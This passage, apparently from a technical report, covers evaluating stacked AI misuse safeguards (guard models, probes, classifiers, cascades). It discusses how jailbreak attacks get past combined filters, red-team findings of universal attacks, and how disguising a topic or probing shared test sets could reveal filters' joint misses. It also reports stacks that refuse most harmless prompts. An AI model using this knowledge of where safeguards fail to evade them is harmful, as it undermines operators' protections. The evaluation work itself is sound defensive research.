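(The priming prompt and the aggregator never block a prompt themselves, but they change how the target model answers.)

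The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe have a φ of 1 with each other because neither blocked anything and the target model gave the same answers behind both. Both safeguards appeared to succeed whenever the model refused and to fail whenever it complied. The correlation therefore reflects the target model's refusals, not what either filter can detect, and isn't evidence that the filters have identical weaknesses.

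Comparing the filters with the unprotected model exposes this, because each filter also has a φ of 1 with that model. If the evaluator recorded only the filters' own verdicts, φ would be undefined, which would be the warning sign.

This effect explains most of the correlations in the test. In 18 of the 21 pairs, at most one safeguard changed how the target model answered or blocked most of the prompts. For these pairs, Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted φ to within 0.04 by taking the smaller of the two safeguards' correlations with the unprotected model.

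A filter can also block many prompts without preventing much harm. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test with Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts. Its φ with the unprotected model was still 0.97, because Llama-2 would have refused almost all of those prompts anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts but stopped more that would have succeeded, and its φ was 0.52. These results fit Karne's conclusion that a monitor's value depends on the model it protects and the traffic it receives.

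Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated a guard's blocks from the target model's refusals by counting occurrences of the fixed message the guard returns when it blocks a request. Evaluators can do this with responses they have already collected. With disguised harmful requests, the guard model WildGuard produced 41% to 45% of the refusals, and the target model produced the rest.

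The test setup can greatly change the share of refusals that come from the guard. WildGuard produced 99% of the refusals when the evaluators gave it the plain request behind each disguised one, which a deployed guard would never receive. It produced none when requests arrived in a format it couldn't read.

The total number of refusals can hide such a gap. Given 100 harmful requests in that format, a system with a text-only guard refused 91, and a system with a guard that could read the format refused all 100. But the text-only guard had blocked none of them, while the other guard had blocked 99. Text-only guards also blocked none of 200 harmless requests in the same format. Zhang and colleagues describe such a guard as blind to the format rather than inaccurate, because it gives harmful and harmless requests the same verdict.

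To measure how much harm a guard prevents, the evaluator needs to run the same requests without it, rather than just count its blocks.

### What got past the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the assembled stack. The likelihood filter came first, followed by the token-anomaly filter, the probes, the guard model, the priming prompt and the aggregator. They compared the result with a forecast from the separate attacks, which counted a behaviour as getting past the stack only if it had got past every member separately. They did the same for four pairs and for a stack without the guard model:

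| Stack | Forecast from separate attacks | Measured | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All seven safeguards** | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| **Six safeguards, without the guard model** | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| **Likelihood and token-anomaly filters** | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| **Both probes** | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| **Middle-layer probe and priming prompt** | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| **Token-anomaly filter and aggregator** | 59% | 66% | 65% |

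(The figures are shares of harmful behaviours that got through, so lower is better.)

The guard model stopped so many attacks that the full stack's results provide little information about the other safeguards. Without it, attacks succeeded more often than forecast against the six-safeguard stack and all four pairs, and all five differences were statistically significant. The six safeguards together did better than the best of them alone, but they reduced attack success by only 7 percentage points, not the forecast 17.

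Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to interaction between the safeguards, but chance in the attack could also explain much of it. With no safeguard, each run succeeds on 74% of behaviours, but at a φ of 0.62, two runs both succeed on only about 67%. The same method would therefore forecast 67% for a pair of safeguards that did nothing, when a single attack on that pair would succeed on 74%. This 7-point difference is similar to the 7 to 9 points found for the four pairs. For the six-safeguard stack, the forecast is pushed down further because it counts a behaviour only if six separate attacks all succeed.

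None of the four pairs let through fewer attempts than its stronger filter alone. With 300 attempts per pair, the test could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points. None of the pairs included the guard model, so the result doesn't show whether two effective filters would work well together.

Luo and Han's results are more encouraging on that point. On the same two older models, a pair of input guards cut attack success by 82%, a pair of output guards cut it by 84%, and all four together cut it by 95%. However, Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on unprotected models, and they acknowledge that this may have left out attacks aimed at particular defences.

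The choice of attack can change which safeguard looks best. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a second automated attack that tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts as the main one. It succeeded on 22% of behaviours with no safeguard and 19% with the guard model, compared with only 3% for the main attack against the guard model. The second attack had its lowest success rate, 7%, against the priming prompt, which had made no measurable difference to the main attack.

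When *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested its two-stage cascade, nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found a jailbreak that elicited detailed answers to all the test questions. Experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### What the whole stack refused

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested each safeguard on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. They counted a prompt as falsely refused if either a filter blocked it or the target model refused it. The unprotected model refused 8% of the prompts, and with a single safeguard the rate ranged from 8% to 39%. Sixty of the prompts were refused in at least one of the separate tests.

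If the safeguards only blocked, the assembled stack would refuse the same 60 harmless prompts. It refused 83, including 23 that the system had not refused with any single safeguard. This is clearer evidence of interaction than the attack results, because testing harmless prompts involves no random search and the count was the same in all three runs. The likely cause is that the priming prompt and the aggregator both change how the target model answers, and together they can produce refusals that neither produces alone.

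On another 400 harmless prompts, from OR-Bench, the separate refusals covered 90% and the assembled stack refused 99.5%.

Assuming independence would have forecast 81% for the first set of prompts, close to the measured 83%, but only because two errors nearly cancelled. The forecast would have ignored both the overlap between the safeguards' separate refusals, which lowered the total to 60%, and their interaction, which then raised it to 83%. *CivicShield* also assumes independence when it combines estimated false-positive rates for the seven layers of its own design into an overall rate of 7.8%. It didn't run the layers together to check that figure.

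A rate of 83% isn't typical of stacked filters. Luo and Han tested their combinations on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Without defences, neither model refused any of the prompts. A pair of input guards raised the refusal rate to 1.2%, and a combination of two input and two output guards raised it to 7% to 8%.

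An operator can measure refusals on real traffic without affecting users by running a shadow deployment, in which the new stack classifies live requests but its decisions are not enforced. The 0.05% refusal rate for Anthropic's production cascade comes from a month-long shadow deployment that ended on January 1, 2026. Such a test also evaluates the second-stage classifier on the traffic that the first stage sends it, instead of on a general sample.

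### Older models, one order and uncertain grades

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat are much older and smaller than the models that companies now deploy. On Llama-2, so few attacks succeeded that the baseline was unstable, with correlations of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17 between pairs of runs. Using only the first two runs would have been misleading, because they gave a baseline of 0.50, which no pair of filters exceeded. Adding the third run lowered the average to 0.30, and eight pairs were above that.

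The six-safeguard stack let through 6.3% of behaviours on Llama-2. The forecast was 1.3%, and the stack's best member alone let through 5.3%. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, the full stack let through none of 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless prompt. They report the first result as no success within the attack's budget, not as proof that the stack is secure. They suggest first running the attack and the harmless prompts on the unprotected model, to check that the attack sometimes succeeds and that the model doesn't already refuse nearly everything.

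The study tested only one order of layers, and Luo and Han's results suggest that another order could perform differently. The test of all safeguards on the same 800 prompts used only one run, so it can't show how much its correlations would vary between runs.

Four of the filters had thresholds set to flag 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. At that threshold, the middle-layer probe flagged 26% of the harmless benchmark prompts, so the filters weren't compared at equal false-positive rates on those prompts. Looser thresholds might have let the inactive filters catch some attacks.

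The grading adds uncertainty. When the language model graded the same answer twice, its verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed 4.7% of the time. It also declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second model judged 167 of those to be harmful. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rate against most safeguards by 7 to 9 percentage points.

One of the researchers also graded 618 answers, most of which had been difficult for the first model, without seeing the automated verdicts. The researcher judged 494 of them harmful, compared with the models' 402. Using these human grades where available lowered the baseline correlation to 0.59, and no pair without the guard model exceeded it. Grading errors can't explain the difference between 74% attack success with no safeguard and 3% with the guard model, but they could affect the ranking of the other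 six safeguards, most of which differ by only a few percentage points.

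## Reporting a layered evaluation

An operator choosing between B and C will often rely on a summary written by someone else, perhaps the filter's developer. A summary that gives only each filter's recall leaves out the joint miss rate. Adding that rate takes almost no extra work, because an evaluator who has run both filters on the same cases already has the counts.

### What a report needs

| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
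|---|---|
| The rule for combining the filters, and their order | Applying results for the OR rule to a stack that blocks only when both filters agree |
| Thresholds, prompts and the model version behind each verdict | Crediting today's stack with an older model's results |
| Source, selection and number of test cases | Treating cases that a filter helped to select as a fair sample |
| Joint verdict counts, with harmful and harmless cases separate | Guessing at shared misses from how often the filters agree |
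| Each filter's recall alone, beside the candidate's residual recall | Adding a filter that catches what the deployed one already catches |
| The measured joint miss rate, beside the independence forecast | Presenting multiplied miss rates as a result |
| The stack's false-positive rate, and the best single filter's recall at that rate | Crediting the second filter with gains that a looser threshold would also bring |
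| Results for each kind of harm | Overlooking a gap that a good average conceals |
| Whether a referral to a human counts as a catch | Crediting a filter for harm that nobody goes on to stop |
| Whether anyone attacked the assembled stack, and with what access and effort | Reading results on fixed cases as protection against attackers |

Evaluators have to take the model version from the log of each call, because the name in a configuration file may not identify it. Yang sent 1,638 requests to DeepSeek under the general name deepseek-chat, and every logged response came from deepseek-v4-flash. Yang's GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the version, date or temperature (a setting that controls randomness), so nobody can reproduce them.

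The report should also describe the text each filter received. Yang's rules received the human-written description of each action, but the judges did not. When Yang reran the rules without the descriptions, only 2 of their 560 verdicts on harmful actions changed, but readers would not have known this unless Yang had reported it.

For the last item, the report needs to specify what "failing together" means. Alotaibi and Ahmed label each claim as applying to the same behaviours, the same prompts or the whole stack. They started doing this after describing defences in an earlier version of their study as failing on the same inputs, although the attack had written different prompts for each defence. They also report the size of the main attack (30 rounds of 24 candidate prompts each) and what the attacker knew about each defence. Without those details, a low attack success rate could mean either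 a strong filter or a weak attack.

Yang's report also lists seven conclusions that later checks overturned, and it describes the check in each case. One was that the layer with the worst score on its own adds the most to the stack. This seemed true of the rules until Yang tested the crude list of 50 patterns, which scored far worse and added far less. Including the overturned conclusions helps readers judge how much to trust the remaining ones.

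### A one-page report on B and C

Here is a completed report for the worked example, with the 560 harmful requests used earlier and 10,000 harmless ones. All the figures are invented, including the split between cyberattacks and weapons. Brackets give approximate 95% intervals.

| | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule and order** | OR rule; both filters read the original request | Same |
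| **Thresholds** | Each filter flags 1% of harmless requests | Same |
| **Versions** | Fixed for the test and logged for every request | Same |
| **Selection of cases** | Independent of all three filters' verdicts | Same |
| **Harmful requests: both catch / only A / only candidate / both miss** | 430 / 74 / 18 / 38 | 302 / 202 / 34 / 22 |
| **Harmless requests: both flag / only A / only candidate / neither** | 41 / 59 / 59 / 9,841 | 1 / 99 / 99 / 9,801 |
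| **Recall alone: A, candidate** | 90%, 80% | 90%, 60% |
| **Candidate's residual recall** | 32% (21% to 45%) | 61% (48% to 72%) |
| **Joint miss rate, measured** | 6.8% (5.0% to 9.2%) | 3.9% (2.6% to 5.9%) |
| **Joint miss rate, independence forecast** | 2% | 4% |
| **Stack's false-positive rate** | 1.6% (1.4% to 1.9%) | 2.0% (1.7% to 2.3%) |
| **Recall at that rate: stack, A alone** | 93.2%, 92% | 96.1%, 93% |
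| **A's misses caught: cyberattacks** | 14 of 36 | 28 of 36 |
| **A's misses caught: weapons** | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| **Referrals to a human** | None; the filters only flag or pass | Same |
| **Attack on the assembled stack** | Not done | Not done |

Both the residual recall and the joint miss rate show that C is the better addition to A. Someone who had only the filters' separate scores would choose B, and adding the stacks' false-positive rates would make B look even better. But A with B has the lower false-positive rate only because the two filters' false flags overlap.

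The rows on kinds of harm show that nearly all of C's advantage comes from cyberattacks. On weapons, C catches six of A's 20 misses and B catches four, and the exact intervals for those shares (12% to 54% and 6% to 44%) largely overlap. An operator mainly worried about weapons would have little reason to prefer C on this evidence and should ask for more weapons cases.

Readers can also use the joint counts to calculate results that the evaluator didn't report, such as how each pair would perform under the AND rule. The counts apply only to the thresholds used, so the evaluator should repeat them at several thresholds or publish each filter's score on every case.

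### What system cards report

AI developers usually describe their safety tests in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. OpenAI's older *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives separate figures for the two tiers of a cascade. ChatGPT agent could browse the web and run code. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but added safeguards as a precaution.

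The first tier of the cascade is a fast classifier that checks whether content is about biology. If so, the content goes to the second tier, a reasoning model that decides whether it falls into a dangerous category and whether the user may see it. The cascade checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. OpenAI also trained the agent itself to refuse dangerous requests or give only general answers. The card reports these results:

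| Layer | Task | Test cases | Success rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own training | Give a safe response | Hard prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates | 87.9% | n/a |
| Agent's own training | Give a safe response | Risky prompts that resemble real traffic | 96.9% | n/a |
| First tier | Recognise biology | Text representing real traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
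| Second tier | Recognise dangerous biology | Hard cases that experts labelled | 83.8% | 64.7% |

(For the two tiers, the success rate is recall.)

OpenAI doesn't multiply these figures to estimate how often a dangerous answer would get past every layer, and the published figures aren't enough to justify doing so. Multiplying them would imply that the two tiers together catch 96.0% of 83.8%, or 80.4%, and miss 19.6%. The agent responds unsafely to 12.1% of the red-teamers' prompts, so 2.4% of those prompts would get a dangerous answer past every layer.

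The first tier's 96.0% is its recall on biology content in general, and its recall on dangerous biology content could be lower. If 1% of biology content is dangerous, 100,000 pieces would include 1,000 dangerous ones. The classifier would miss 4,000 pieces, which could in principle include all 1,000. That is very unlikely, because most dangerous requests are plainly about biology, but a user trying to get past the filter might disguise the topic.

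The second-tier monitor probably catches a larger share of ordinary dangerous content than the 83.8% it caught in testing, because the test cases include jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, as well as borderline cases.

Even if every figure applied to the same harmful prompts, the overlap between the layers' failures would be unknown. The cascade would miss between 16.2% and 20.2% of the prompts, depending on how much the two tiers' misses overlapped. The share that got past both the cascade and the agent's own training could be from zero to 12.1%.

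The card comes close to providing the missing number, which is the cascade's residual recall. According to the card, the other safeguards are needed for the prompts on which the agent's training fails. OpenAI could have measured residual recall by running the cascade on the agent's unsafe responses to those prompts. Testing each tier on cases suited to it is a sensible way to improve that tier, but the results can't be combined into a figure for the stack.

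The card also omits the number of cases behind the success rates in the table. If the monitor's test had 100 dangerous cases, the interval around its recall would run from about 76% to 90%, and with 1,000 it would run from about 81% to 86%.

It also gives precision instead of false-positive rates, and converting one to the other requires the base rate. The first tier's false-positive rate would be about 1.8% if 5% of its test content was about biology, and about 8.6% if 20% was. A false flag there only sends harmless content to the second tier, which mostly just uses extra compute. A false flag by the second tier blocks a legitimate answer, but we can't tell how often that happens in ordinary use from the tier's 64.7% precision on hard cases.

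*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside review, cites 88% and 97% for the agent's training and 84% for the monitor "on another set". It calls the protections moderately robust and warns that sophisticated users may do better against them. That is a fair reading, but readers can't determine from such figures how well the protections work together.

### Attacks on the whole product

OpenAI also had people attack the product with several layers running. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI then fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The share of submissions over the thresholds isn't a miss rate, because the red-teamers chose which conversations to submit and thought 69 of them were safe. They also tested early versions of the cascade, not the released one.

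FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours on the product and found three partial vulnerabilities, which let attacks past some layers but not all. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks (methods that work on many different requests), and OpenAI patched all seven. These tests found weaknesses that would not have shown up in the recall figures. But testers who stop when they find a weakness don't measure how often attacks succeed, so an operator can't use their results to compare two candidate filters.

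SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows the value of testing a model with and without its outer filters. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received several versions of one OpenAI model. Some had all the production safeguards, one had the biological classifiers switched off, and another had neither the classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards.

One test used requests for help with evading screening, presumably the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. Every version with production safeguards refused. An early version without the classifiers rarely did, so the classifiers accounted for nearly all the refusals. Testing only the full stack would have hidden this, and testing only without classifiers would have made the product look far more dangerous than it was. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version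 that refused every request even without the classifiers.

A change like that also affects the value of other filters, because it changes which requests the model answers. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes a similar disclosure from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that the company adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries after their resistance to jailbreaks had declined. Residual recall measured before such a change describes the earlier stack.

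The papers on Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's cascades, described earlier, are more informative about combined performance because both include results for the complete system. Google DeepMind's paper also gives separate results for its probe and its language model on the same test sets, but these don't determine the joint miss rate.

### What guidelines ask for

In its 2025 guidance on evaluating misuse safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to define what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they are sufficient, and plan to reassess them after release. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to report to the EU's AI Office on their most capable models, including the measures they take against severe risks. Under both documents, developers can largely choose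 the form of the evidence, so a company could presumably comply by reporting separate scores for each layer.

Medical research has a more detailed standard called STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. The 2015 version has 30 items, including the cut-off for a positive result and whether researchers chose it in advance, how they handled indeterminate results, and how many patients took part at each stage. These correspond closely to a filter's threshold, its referrals to a human and the selection of test cases. The checklist also includes confidence intervals and a table of test results against the true diagnosis.

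The STARD table compares a single test with the truth, so an evaluator could complete one table for filter A and another for filter B, satisfy the checklist and still leave out the joint miss rate. Adapting STARD for stacked filters would require adding the joint verdict counts.

### Secrecy, small samples and access

A developer has a good reason not to publish the text of joint misses, since each one is a request that gets past every filter. The number of joint misses reveals much less, because an attacker who learns that A and B both missed 38 of 560 requests still doesn't know what those 38 contained. Breaking that number down by kind of harm is riskier because it could show attackers where to concentrate. The developer could publish broad categories and give the detailed ones only to vetted researchers, though a broad category may hide the gap that the breakdown was meant to reveal.

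A developer can publish each filter's verdict on every case, rather than only totals, and still withhold the text. Yang did this for all 1,119 actions and shares the withheld material only on request, because the dangerous actions are commands and code written as attacks. Anyone can use the verdicts to check the correlations and joint miss rates or calculate new ones, but would need the withheld material to check the labels, find out what the missed cases have in common or repeat the test of the extra cloud rules.

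Withholding the text of a case protects it only if the text isn't already public. Two of Yang's three collections, totaling 930 actions, were already public, so anyone who can match the verdicts to those texts can find the joint misses. The risk is probably small, since none of the actions is a new exploit or targets a live system. An operator whose test set contains real requests for help with weapons would need to be stricter about what it releases.

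Developers can share the most sensitive material with a few trusted testers. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute its policy text and the monitor's written reasoning, neither of which is public, and says this made weaknesses easier to find. It also keeps its full safeguards report internal and publishes only a summary. The public then has to trust the testers' account and the developer's choice of testers.

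Joint counts are often too small to give a reliable estimate, especially within one kind of harm, but they are still worth publishing with an interval. If 560 harmful requests fell equally into eight kinds, A would miss about seven of each. A candidate that caught two of the seven would have a measured residual recall of 29%, but the true figure could be from 4% to 71%. Publishing the interval shows readers how uncertain the 29% is. Publishing the count lets other evaluators add their own cases, which they couldn't do with a percentage alone, though pooling works only if everyone tests the same versions at the same thresholds. The interval also doesn't account for differences between the test set and real traffic.

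Outside developers often can't run the deployed filter, and this is the hardest objection to answer. François and colleagues note that most closed models offered through an online interface have built-in safety mechanisms, and that some of these interfaces don't return the probability scores needed for certain accuracy measures. A developer who gets only verdicts can count joint misses at the operator's threshold but can't compare stacks at equal false-positive rates. If the interface doesn't show which layer refused a request, the developer can't count the two filters' joint misses either.

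The operator and the developer could measure the joint results without either handing over a filter. The developer would run the candidate on a shared set of cases and send the verdicts to the operator, who would combine them with A's and return the joint counts. However, a developer who sent verdicts that flagged only one harmful case would learn from the counts whether A caught that case, and could find all of A's misses in the set by repeating this for each harmful case. The operator would therefore have to limit the number of submissions.

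A developer could also tune a candidate to the shared cases, so the final comparison should use cases that only the operator has. The developer must then give the operator the candidate or access to it, and the operator must agree to run the test. An operator that sells its own filters may not want to help a competitor.
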